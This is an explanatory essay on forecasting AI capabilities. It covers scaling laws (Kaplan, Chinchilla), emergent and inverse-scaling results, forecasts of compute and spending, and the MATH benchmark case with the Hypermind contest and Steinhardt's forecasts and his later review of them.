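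They also point to trends that ended because companies no longer wanted them to continue. Processor makers stopped raising clock speeds in the 2000s when it became too costly and no longer helped much, and airlines preferred fuel efficiency to speed. In both cases, the earlier data showed no sign of a plateau. In 2024 they wrote that language model scaling might have a couple of orders of magnitude left or might already be over. Defenders of scaling also have historical analogies, and *Scaling Laws and Likely Limits to AI* notes that choosing a metric is a basic difficulty for both sides.

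In another 2024 essay they criticised the probabilities that people assign to AI causing human extinction. A forecaster might base such an estimate on how often similar events have happened, on a tested model of the process or on personal judgment. They argued that there are no similar events and no tested model, and that a good record on short-range questions does not show that someone's judgment is reliable for rare, distant events.

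This objection applies to Yudkowsky as much as to anyone who extends a curve. It is also hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's own view that there was virtually no chance scaling alone would produce general intelligence. Industry insiders' judgments have not been steadier. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, describes how the industry's belief in continued scaling gave way within about a month, after news reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into problems with their next models. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on adoption, arguing that AI would change the economy over decades, as earlier general technologies had, even if the models improved quickly.

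### Three claims about limits

Arguments about the limits of neural networks often go wrong because people confuse claims of different strengths. A single counterexample refutes the strongest claim, "No neural network can do this." Marcus's 2018 paper does not make that claim. He wrote that there was nothing wrong with the underlying mathematics, and allowed that with infinite data a deep network could represent any finite deterministic mapping. His 2022 Nautilus article has a much more sweeping title, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, but in an earlier Nautilus piece, *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, he had called deep learning a terrific tool for some kinds of problem.

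The claim "this architecture cannot do this" is narrower, and researchers can sometimes prove it. A network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of sequential steps before each word it produces, so it cannot complete a calculation that needs more steps before it starts to answer. If it writes out intermediate results, it gets more steps, and the limit no longer applies to the system as people use it. Designers can also change the architecture. Marcus himself gives the example of convolution, which lets a network recognise an object wherever it appears in an image and solved one version of his copying problem. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, and developers of language models soon moved to the transformer. The 2026 restatement of Marcus's case makes an even weaker claim, because an ability that the architecture does not guarantee may still come from training.

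Narayanan and Kapoor claim that more scale alone will not be enough, and much of what Marcus wrote in 2018 amounts to the same claim. This view was once common. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), most AI researchers before the 2020s looked to changes in architecture for progress. Hardly anyone tests the claim, because companies increase scale while also changing the data, the training methods and the tools a model can use. When a new model succeeds at something, critics and enthusiasts can disagree about whether scale or the other changes were responsible. The claim may well be true and still be of little help in forecasting what next year's systems will do.

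### From a cause to a date

Forecasters who know that a cause of a trend will run out can sometimes estimate when. Suppose training sets must grow by a factor g each year to keep a trend going, and the usable stock of text is N times the largest set so far. The stock then lasts log N / log g years. If, for illustration, N is 20 and g is 2.5, that is about 3.3 years, and halving the estimate of the stock brings the date forward by only about nine months. The date also depends on g, which the forecaster gets by extending a trend. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that data never simply runs out, because there is always more at a higher price.

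A forecaster who can tell when one cause of progress will end may still know little about what will replace it. An engineer in 2003 could have foreseen that heat would soon stop clock speeds from rising, but would have been wrong to conclude that computing power would stall, because manufacturers turned to chips that do many calculations in parallel. Graphics processors of that kind made the 2012 ImageNet result practical. Similarly, even if Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the shortage of text, reinforcement learning gave developers another way to improve their models.

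A forecast can also warn that a trend may end without identifying a cause. Farmer and Lafond's model gave a rough probability that solar prices would fail to fall, without modeling the reasons they might. Such a probability is useful, but it cannot identify which trend will stall. An argument from causes can, if it rests on a fact as certain as Meehl's broken leg and as closely tied to the outcome. The result of Marcus's copying experiment is certain enough, but its tie to the outcome is doubtful because current networks differ from his in size, design and training.

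Yudkowsky's reactor example combines trend extrapolation with reasoning from mechanism. As Enrico Fermi's team added layers to the pile in 1942, they measured the neutron count. Their theory implied that the reciprocal of the count, corrected for the pile's size, would fall to zero at the critical point. They plotted it, extended the line and worked out in advance which layer would start the chain reaction. For AI, Christiano has suggested tracking the factor by which AI speeds up further AI research, but nobody has a tested theory that shows whether this factor has a critical value or what it would be.

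## Predicting the next model from scaling curves and compute

A company can usually afford only one full-size training run for a large language model, so its engineers have to choose the model's size and the amount of training text beforehand, based on the results of much smaller runs. Trend extrapolation probably has cleaner data for this problem than for any other in AI forecasting.

### The scaling law and its correction

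The engineers extrapolate the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large sample. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The loss fell along a power law as model size, data or compute grew. For compute spent as efficiently as possible, they fitted

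L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050,

where C is in petaflop-days, each worth 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. With 1,000 petaflop-days the formula gives a loss of 1.88, which means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 15%. With 10,000 the loss is 1.68 and the probability 19%, and with 100,000 they are 1.49 and 22%. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 0.89, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The gains are small, but they arrive very regularly.

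Kaplan and colleagues also used their fits to recommend that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. They favored size even though, in their separate fits, doubling the data cuts the loss slightly more than doubling the parameters does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model also learns more from each token, and so needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

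Developers mostly followed the advice. GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and several other models trained on about 300 billion tokens each, while the largest had 530 billion parameters. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, with the same amount of compute. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher.

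Their formula shows where Gopher lost out. With N for parameters and D for tokens, it is

L = 1.693 + 406.4 / N^0.3392 + 410.7 / D^0.2849.

The constant represents the unpredictability of language, which scaling cannot remove. For Gopher, the size term is 0.05 and the data term is 0.22, giving a loss of about 1.97. For Chinchilla, the terms are 0.09 and 0.14, giving a loss of about 1.92. Gopher's loss is higher because it was trained on too little text, although the model was large enough.

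Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier result partly to how Kaplan's team set up its training runs. Engineers lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the network, over the course of a run. Kaplan's team used one schedule for every model and treated the loss partway through a long run as the final loss of a shorter run. In a run planned to be short, the learning rate would have fallen sooner and the final loss would have been lower. Most of Kaplan's models were also very small, many with fewer than 100 million parameters.

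*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) found that explanation incomplete. Kaplan's team had left out embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into numbers. The table is a negligible share of a large model, but it makes up half of a model with around 10 million other parameters. When Pearce and Song generated artificial data from Chinchilla's formula, using Kaplan's model sizes and parameter count, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.74 or 0.78, depending on the constants they used. Kaplan's team had reported 0.73, and the Chinchilla paper had reported 0.50. Pearce and Song also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

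A curve that fit well over many orders of magnitude was misleading for two years, and nothing in the fit showed that it was wrong. Researchers found the error by varying what the first team had held fixed, and they corrected it with another, better-designed extrapolation.

### A forecast made before the result

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a prediction of GPT-4's final loss, made shortly after the training run began and without using any partial results. The company fitted L(C) = aC^b + c to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of the compute, where c again stands for the loss that remains however large the model. It measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI reports that the prediction was highly accurate and shows the fit on a graph, but gives no figure for the error.

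OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve the short programming problems in HumanEval. It registered the predictions before training finished, based on models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows the prediction for the third-easiest group, which was very close. According to the report, predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

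OpenAI's forecast is good evidence that loss can be predicted across four orders of magnitude of compute, though the company chose which results to publish. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that OpenAI never disclosed its methodology. The forecast also required small models built the same way as the large one, which outsiders don't have.

The same report includes a trend that reversed on a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. In the worked examples, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, but in the final question a good bet loses or a bad one wins. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse, apparently because they judged the bet by its outcome. GPT-4 did much better than the trend implied.

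### Whole benchmarks and single tasks

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tests whether loss predicts what a model can do, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubted, using models from many developers. David Owen took 36 models from 11 families and converted each one's size and data into the compute that would reach the same loss if divided optimally between the two. He fitted S-shaped curves to the scores of the weaker models and checked them against the stronger ones. For a whole benchmark, extrapolating over a tenfold increase in compute gave an average error of 6 percentage points. For single tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200, his full paper puts the average error at 18 points. Epoch AI reports errors below 10% for more than half of the tasks, so the average error on the rest must be about 26 points or more, if both figures describe the same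 extrapolations.

*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, had reached the bleaker conclusion that a task's gain between two model sizes did not predict its gain at the next step up. For Google's PaLM, the improvement from 8 to 62 billion parameters explained only 4% of the variation in the improvement from 62 to 540 billion.

Part of the reason is sampling noise. Suppose a task has 100 questions and a model gets about half of them right. Its score has a standard error of 5 points, and the difference between two such models' scores has a standard error of about 7. If a benchmark averages 57 such tasks, as many as MMLU has subjects, independent errors mostly cancel and the standard error of the difference falls to about 1 point.

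The post's author replied that noise alone would produce a correlation of −0.5, because a lucky score for the middle model raises the first gain and lowers the second. Commenters answered that some real signal could offset this and leave the correlation near zero. One noted that the smallest models were guessing on MMLU, which has four options per question.

Tasks also differ in when they become learnable. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks with one formula, score = σ(α(C − D)). Here C is a model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores respond, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. For illustration, if α = 3, a model one unit below a benchmark's difficulty scores about 5%. If capability then rises by 0.55 units a year, the rate they estimate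 for leading models, the next three yearly scores are about 21%, 57% and 88%. Although capability rises steadily, a forecaster who had seen only the first score or two would have had little basis for predicting the later ones. An average over many tasks is smoother because the tasks reach the steep part of the curve at different times.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried to predict performance on single tasks under much better conditions. They trained 16 small models with the same design and data mixture as two larger ones, using 1% of the larger models' compute. They predicted the loss on each task, then converted it into accuracy. On four tasks their predictions came within about 2 points of the actual accuracy. On the other four the average error was 6.9 points, and on a set of school science questions they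 predicted 51.5% for a model that scored 61.9%. They had already excluded two hard cases, tasks on which the small models' scores did not rise steadily.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because a model picks the right option only if it gives that option more probability than any of the wrong ones. As *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* explains, a forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers too. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) got a much better result in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, with a predictor that accounted for over 95% of the variation in BIG-Bench results. That result is less relevant to forecasting the next model because they split the records at random, so the predictor was filling gaps between known results, whereas a forecaster has to go beyond them.

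*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) still describes scaling laws for test performance as much noisier and less reliable than those for loss. One cause is post-training, which can produce large differences in performance between models that used similar amounts of compute.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The most discussed objection to extrapolating from small models is that some abilities appear only once a model reaches a certain size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On three-digit addition and similar arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored near zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, so a trend line through those points would have been flat. Scores then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA showed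 the same pattern, with the rise at about 10²³.

Their best historical case is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be at fault, and proposed trying a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later scored well above chance with the same basic design and about eight times GPT-3's compute. Trend extrapolation and mechanism-based judgment had both failed, since the flat trend and the developers' explanation each suggested that scale would not help.

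Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness comes from the scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while continuous ones show smooth and predictable change. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right independently with probability p earns credit with probability p¹⁰. As p rises through 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the score goes from 0.1% to 3%, 11% and 35%, so a steady improvement in the underlying skill looks sudden on a graph of the score.

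Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they noted that scoring rules without partial credit can't explain sudden gains on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice. The smoother measure also didn't let them predict the scale at which scores would start to rise.

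Later experiments support a mixed conclusion. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on some tasks improves only once pretraining loss falls below a threshold, even with continuous scoring. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models trained on addition that differed only in their random starting points. Their scores formed separate clusters even when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous measure of error.

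The scoring argument seems right for long answers with all-or-nothing credit, where it is useful for forecasters to track the probability of each step and convert it into a score at the end. It doesn't settle the other cases. Forecasters should probably not infer anything about the next model from a flat line at chance level, since the line is equally consistent with an ability that will never appear and one that will appear after one more training run.

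### Trends that turn around

Some scaling curves stay flat and then rise, while others fall first. The Hindsight Neglect task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports 99 submissions and 11 winners, all in the lowest prize category. One winning task asks a model to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. Small models usually manage this, while larger ones more often correct the mistake. Another redefines π as 462 and asks a question that depends on the new value.

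The organisers reasoned that text prediction rewards a model for continuing text the way people usually write it, so more training should make it worse at following instructions that conflict with usual writing patterns. The trend lines showed this decline in models from several companies and across five orders of magnitude of compute.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) then ran the 11 tasks on PaLM in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. The largest version of PaLM had about five times the compute of any model in the contest. Performance still worsened with scale on only four tasks. On six it fell and then rose again, and on one it improved throughout. With one solved example in the prompt, performance on the four that had worsened also turned upwards or levelled off.

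Wei and colleagues suggested, speculatively, that each task contains an easier distractor task. Small models would be able to do neither, medium-sized ones would do the distractor task instead of the real one, and large ones would do the real task. They warned that the tasks remained unsolved, since the largest model often scored no better than the smallest. McKenzie and colleagues found the opposite reversal on a test of whether a model ignores instructions planted in its input, where performance improved with scale and then got worse. A forecaster who extrapolated only from the direction of the curve among small models would have been wrong in both cases.

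### Forecasting compute, spending and data

A scaling curve relates compute to performance, so a forecaster who wants to predict when models will reach a given level of performance must also predict how quickly compute will grow. OpenAI reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or about 11.5-fold a year. That pace did not last, and Epoch AI later estimated growth of four to five times a year between 2010 and 2024. Over six years, a forecaster who used OpenAI's rate would have overestimated compute by a factor of nearly 300.

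Some forecasters reasoned about causes and correctly predicted that cost would end the compute trend. Rose Hadshar, in a comparison written with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes teams from the institute's 2022 tournament. One team calculated that the largest run in 2021 would have had to cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion to stay on trend, whereas GPT-3 had cost only about $4.6 million. It added that by 2023 or 2024 the trend would require $200 billion, more than the biggest companies could spend.

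Many of the same forecasters then overcorrected and predicted too little growth in spending. Some thought costs had levelled off at around $10 million and would stay there. Hadshar inferred from the tournament's median forecasts that superforecasters expected spending on the largest run to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, and experts by 5.7% to 19.5%. Epoch AI extrapolated growth of 34% to 91% a year from past spending. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $35 million, below Epoch AI's estimate of $60 million for 2023.

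The intervals are not strictly comparable, because the tournament's cover growth to 2050. At Epoch AI's upper rate of 91% a year, $60 million would grow by then to many times the world's present annual output, so it makes no sense to extend that rate so far. In the short run, though, even Epoch AI's range looks low. If compute grows fourfold a year, spending must at least double each year unless the price of computation falls by more than half, and prices have fallen much more slowly than that.

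Forecasters in the tournament also predicted how much more efficiently developers would train image classifiers. The last published figure was a 44-fold gain over about seven years, or 0.23 orders of magnitude a year. Superforecasters gave a range of 0.09 to 0.2, below the past rate. Some reasoned that such fast growth usually slows, and others that nobody was updating the table of results any more. Epoch AI's range for language and vision together was 0.21 to 0.65.

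Forecasters who expected slower growth often cited a shortage of text, a concern that followed from the Chinchilla result. A hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text under Chinchilla's rule, compared with about 3.5 times under Kaplan's, so developers would run out much sooner. One tournament team concluded in 2022 that GPT-4 would probably not be significantly larger than Chinchilla. That forecast can't be checked against OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which omits the model's size.

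Epoch AI forecast in 2022 that developers would probably exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 it forecast that training sets would match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. The two forecasts define the stock differently, and the date depends heavily on what counts as usable text. Developers did not economise on text in the meantime. The smaller of the two target models in Bhagia and colleagues, released in 2024, used nearly 600 tokens per parameter, about 30 times the Chinchilla ratio, and they note that most recent models go well past the Chinchilla ratio. Chinchilla's rule minimises the compute needed to train a model to a given loss, but a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run.

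### After the reports of a slowdown

The estimates by Ho and colleagues give some support to the news reports of late 2024 that weakened the industry's confidence in larger pretraining runs. On their scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 in March 2023. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest chat model so far, scored 2.09. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had already scored 2.28 two months earlier, and GPT-5, also trained to reason before answering, scored 2.65 that August. A forecaster who expected most of the gain to come from pretraining scale would have wrongly favored GPT-4.5 over o1.

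The overall trend continued. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same method with a different scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, using data to December 2025, reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. GPT-5 scored 150 on the index, and Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives 167 for OpenAI's newest flagship, a rise of about 16 points a year. A forecaster who extended the index's trend from 2024 would have been roughly right about 2026 without knowing that reinforcement learning would produce much of the gain.

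## The MATH benchmark: a failed extrapolation and a corrected forecast

In March 2021 a group at Berkeley released the MATH benchmark. Extrapolating from their first results, they argued that no language model of practical size would do well on it without new methods. Less than sixteen months later, a Google model answered half of the questions correctly. Steinhardt, a member of the Berkeley group, had commissioned forecasts in the meantime, and he published his own, with his reasons, soon after the Google result.

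### The figure of 10³⁵ parameters

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced 12,500 problems from American secondary-school mathematics contests, with 5,000 of them reserved for testing. A model has to produce the exact final answer, such as a fraction or an algebraic expression, so guessing rarely helps. Six university students also tried 20 of the problems, with an hour and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

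The best language model, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 6.9%. The group had trained it on a large collection of practice problems and then on MATH itself. A version with 0.1 billion parameters and the same training scored 5.4%. The 15-fold increase in size therefore added 1.5 points, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining the 33.1 points needed to reach 40% would take about 26 more tenfold increases. The resulting model would have about 10³⁵ parameters, more than 10²³ times as many as GPT-3.

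Hendrycks and colleagues called this impractical and concluded that large gains would need new algorithms. They said explicitly that both claims assumed the trend would continue.

The group drew its line from little data, covering just over one tenfold increase in model size, and extended it across 26 more. On a 5,000-question test, the difference between two scores this low has a standard error of about half a percentage point from chance alone. If the true gain had been 1.0 points instead of 1.5, the same method would give 10⁴⁸ parameters, and if it had been 2.0, about 10²⁹. No developer could build any of these models, so the imprecision does not affect the group's conclusion. The choice of what to extrapolate matters much more, because the group varied only model size.

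The group's own experiments suggested that training data could matter as much as model size. The smallest GPT-2 model, after training on the practice problems, did about as well as a GPT-3 model 130 times its size that had not been trained on them.

They also tried having the 1.5-billion-parameter model write out a full solution before answering. This lowered its score from 6.9% to 5.3%, probably because an early mistake made the later steps wrong too. A model half that size got only about 40% of the answers right even when given the whole reference solution except the final answer. Still, they expected written solutions to help once models could write them more reliably. This forecast was based on mechanism and had no date, and it turned out to be correct.

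Other people took the low scores as a sign that MATH would stay hard. Clark (2021), in *Import AI 240*, a widely read AI newsletter, called the benchmark "unbeatable" and presented it as a case where scaling alone did not help. At least one person told Steinhardt's group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Steinhardt's group paid for forecasts through Hypermind, a platform where forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the state of the art on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. On MATH they expected 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt had expected the benchmark to stay hard for some time, and he thought the figure for 2025 was remarkably high. These were the results for the first year:

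| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | multiple-choice exams | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The forecasters' error was smaller than that of a forecast of no change from the 2021 scores, but only by 13% on MATH, compared with 56% on MMLU. Of the four benchmarks, only the adversarial one showed slower progress than forecast. Steinhardt found this worrying because robustness to deliberate interference is a safety property, and it was improving more slowly than general ability.

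The size of the forecasting error on MATH depended on one day. Google announced its result on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. By Google's account, the best published score until then was 6.9%, so if the announcement had come a day later, the forecast would have been 5.8 points too high instead of 37.6 points too low. Because the contest had only one closing date a year, it would not have recorded the jump until 2023.

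The contest's design may partly explain the forecasters' error. The average payout was about $20 per question, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, whose members used a tool without that limit. Their forecast for 2026 put 50.3%, the score reached in 2022, at around the 75th percentile.

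The forecasters might have done better with a different trend. After the result came out, a reader pointed to LAMBADA, a language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% in the paper that introduced it to 49% within a year. When only a few teams have tried a new benchmark, the first serious attempt can produce a very large gain. LAMBADA is a single example chosen in hindsight, so it doesn't establish a base rate. Still, the early history of other benchmarks would have given forecasters reason to use a much wider distribution for MATH than the size trend suggested.

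### What Minerva changed

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe how they built Google's model, Minerva, from PaLM. They continued training PaLM on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, keeping the formulas, which standard text-cleaning tools often strip out. They prompted the model with four worked solutions so that it wrote out its steps. Then they had it generate many solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. This helps because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so wrong answers seldom match.

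They tested three sizes of model, which allows a rough separation of the gains on MATH:

| Parameters | PaLM | With mathematical training | With majority vote as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Extending the 2021 line to 540 billion parameters gives about 10%, and PaLM scored 8.8%. The comparison is loose, because the Berkeley group had trained its models on MATH while PaLM saw only a few examples, but the line was close to what size alone achieved. The extra training added about 25 points to the largest model's score, and the majority vote added about 17 more. Even the smallest Minerva, at a twentieth of GPT-3's size, reached 25.4%, which would have taken about 5 × 10²³ parameters on the 2021 line.

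Increasing model size also helped more once the other changes were in place. Going from 8 to 62 billion parameters raised PaLM's score by 2.9 points and Minerva's, before voting, by 13.5 points. Hendrycks and colleagues had measured the slope for one way of training and prompting a model, and it stopped applying when Google changed the method.

The extrapolation failed because it tracked only model size, while developers could also change the data, the prompts and the way a model chose its answer. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that progress would need new methods. For its Minerva model, Google's team relied on chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting, which other researchers had developed into general techniques only in early 2022. But the new methods were fairly simple and arrived within about a year. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) wrote in *Minerva* that many people had expected such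 problems to require a new architecture, external tools or even a paradigm shift. The model had the same basic design as the earlier models and had no calculator.

Hendrycks and colleagues did not say how long the new methods would take to develop. Their estimate of 10³⁵ parameters made the wait seem long because a model that size is so far out of reach. The estimate shows how impractical it would be to rely on larger models, which has no bearing on how soon somebody will find another method.

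A score of 50% could also have come from memorised answers, so Lewkowycz and colleagues searched the mathematical web pages in the 62-billion-parameter model's training data for the 100 problems on which its correct answers had won the most votes. They found no matches. When they changed the wording or the numbers in twenty problems that the model had solved, it was not clearly more accurate on the originals. They also read a sample of correct answers and found faulty reasoning behind about 8% of them overall, and behind about 30% at the hardest level. The gain was therefore mostly real, though the score somewhat overstates how well the model reasoned about hard problems.

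### Steinhardt's forecast for 2023

On 17 July 2022, less than three weeks after Minerva, Steinhardt published *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, which used several methods to forecast MATH accuracy for June 2023. He estimated past progress at 2.9 points a month, which would lead to 85.1% if it continued. Because progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a large early gain, he guessed that progress on MATH would be 60% as fast, which gives 71%.

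He also put the chance of no significant progress at around 12%. He had counted about 1.7 important language-model papers a year. If such papers arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is 18%. He lowered that figure because a paper aimed specifically at mathematics could also raise the score.

Finally, he listed possible improvements and estimated how many points each might add, basing some estimates on Google's results. For at least 68% of problems, at least one of the 62-billion-parameter Minerva's 256 solutions reached the right answer with sound reasoning, but a majority vote picked the right answer for only 43.4%. Choosing better could therefore add up to 25 points. Steinhardt also thought that PaLM had trained on too little text for its size, as Chinchilla's rule implies, and that correcting this would be like making it four times larger. Making the model nearly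 nine times larger had added about 7 points, so he estimated a gain of about 4.

Given the whole list, a gain of 14 points was easy to imagine, 21 fairly plausible and 28 not out of the question. He combined the approaches to get a median of 71%, then raised it to 73% because the median on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was 74%. His 80% interval ran from 55% to 90%.

The best eligible score in June 2023 was 69.6%, which fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast. It came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI researchers had trained further on mathematics. His median forecast was off by 3.4 points. A forecast of no change would have been off by 19.3 points, and the uncorrected trend by 15.5.

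In *AI forecasting two years in* he went back through the list and estimated what each item had actually contributed:

| Source of improvement | Forecast in July 2022 (points) | Estimate a year later (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing better among sampled answers | 8, perhaps up to 25 | 0 |
| More mathematical training text | about 5 | −1 |
| Better chain of thought | 3 to 5, perhaps up to 10 | 8 |
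| Balancing size and data by Chinchilla's rule | 4, if it happened | 4 |
| A larger model | about 2, if it happened | 5 |
| More general training text | not on the list | 2 |

The estimates add up to 18 points, slightly less than the actual gain of 19.3. Steinhardt had expected about 13 points from the two items he thought most promising, but they contributed −1. He had expected about 10 from the next three, which contributed 17. His total was close partly because these errors cancelled. Answer selection did improve, but only in the method that the rules required him to exclude. The largest gain came from a change he had not quite foreseen. He had been thinking of better prompts, but OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on the model's own correct step-by-step solutions, and had done so only to make the solutions easier to split into steps. Steinhardt inferred the effect of this training from a similar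 experiment on easier problems, in which accuracy rose from 74% to 82%.

His audit is only partly independent of the forecast. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training data, so nobody outside the company could measure each factor's contribution. Some of his later estimates, such as the 4 points for Chinchilla's rule, are the figures he had used a year earlier. He judged his reasoning "good but not great". That seems fair, but the MATH result can't establish whether the list or the slowed-down trend was the better basis for the forecast, because both gave about 71%.

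His MMLU forecast relied more on trends. Chinchilla held the record at 67.5%, but Minerva did much better on the 19 of 57 subjects that cover science and mathematics. Using the better model on each part would add (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points, for a score of 74.2%. He then added 10.8 points for a year of progress at three-quarters of the past rate, which gave 85%, and chose a median of 82% to allow for slower progress. Adding the year's progress to 74.2% arguably counts Minerva's gain twice, and starting from the published record would have given 78%.

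GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. He had expected general improvements in language models to matter more than work specific to the exams, and they did, since OpenAI had not trained the model for the test. Hypermind's forecasters had a median of 72.5%, below what combining Chinchilla and Minerva could already achieve. Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd slightly ahead of himself over the two benchmarks because it had expected somewhat more progress on both, and he had underestimated MMLU by more than he overestimated MATH.

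### Saturation

MMLU ran out of room first, because GPT-4 had come within four points of expert level by March 2023.

MATH took about two years longer. In July 2022 the Metaculus crowd's medians were 83% for June 2024 and 88% for June 2025. Scores passed both figures with OpenAI's o1 and the reasoning models that followed. By June 2025 the best reported score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems drawn from the benchmark, was at least 97.3%. Scores on a subset aren't strictly comparable with scores on the full test, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap from the 52% that Hypermind's forecasters had expected for that date. Leading models had also passed the 90% that the Olympiad medallist scored in 2021, although he had only an hour and worked by hand.

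Researchers still use MATH problems to test weaker systems. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) reports tests in which small models, most of them compressed to use fewer computing resources, had to solve the problems within a fixed number of tokens.

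## Forecasting tournaments and surveys on benchmark scores

Steinhardt forecast scores on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, by himself. Larger groups have also made numerical forecasts of AI scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included several questions about AI. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI trends, asked its readers to make forecasts for 2025. Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed a standing panel of experts.

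### The 2022 tournament

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded participants for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. Four of them concerned test results: MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (multiple-choice questions about long passages) and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability that each group gave to what actually happened:

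| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
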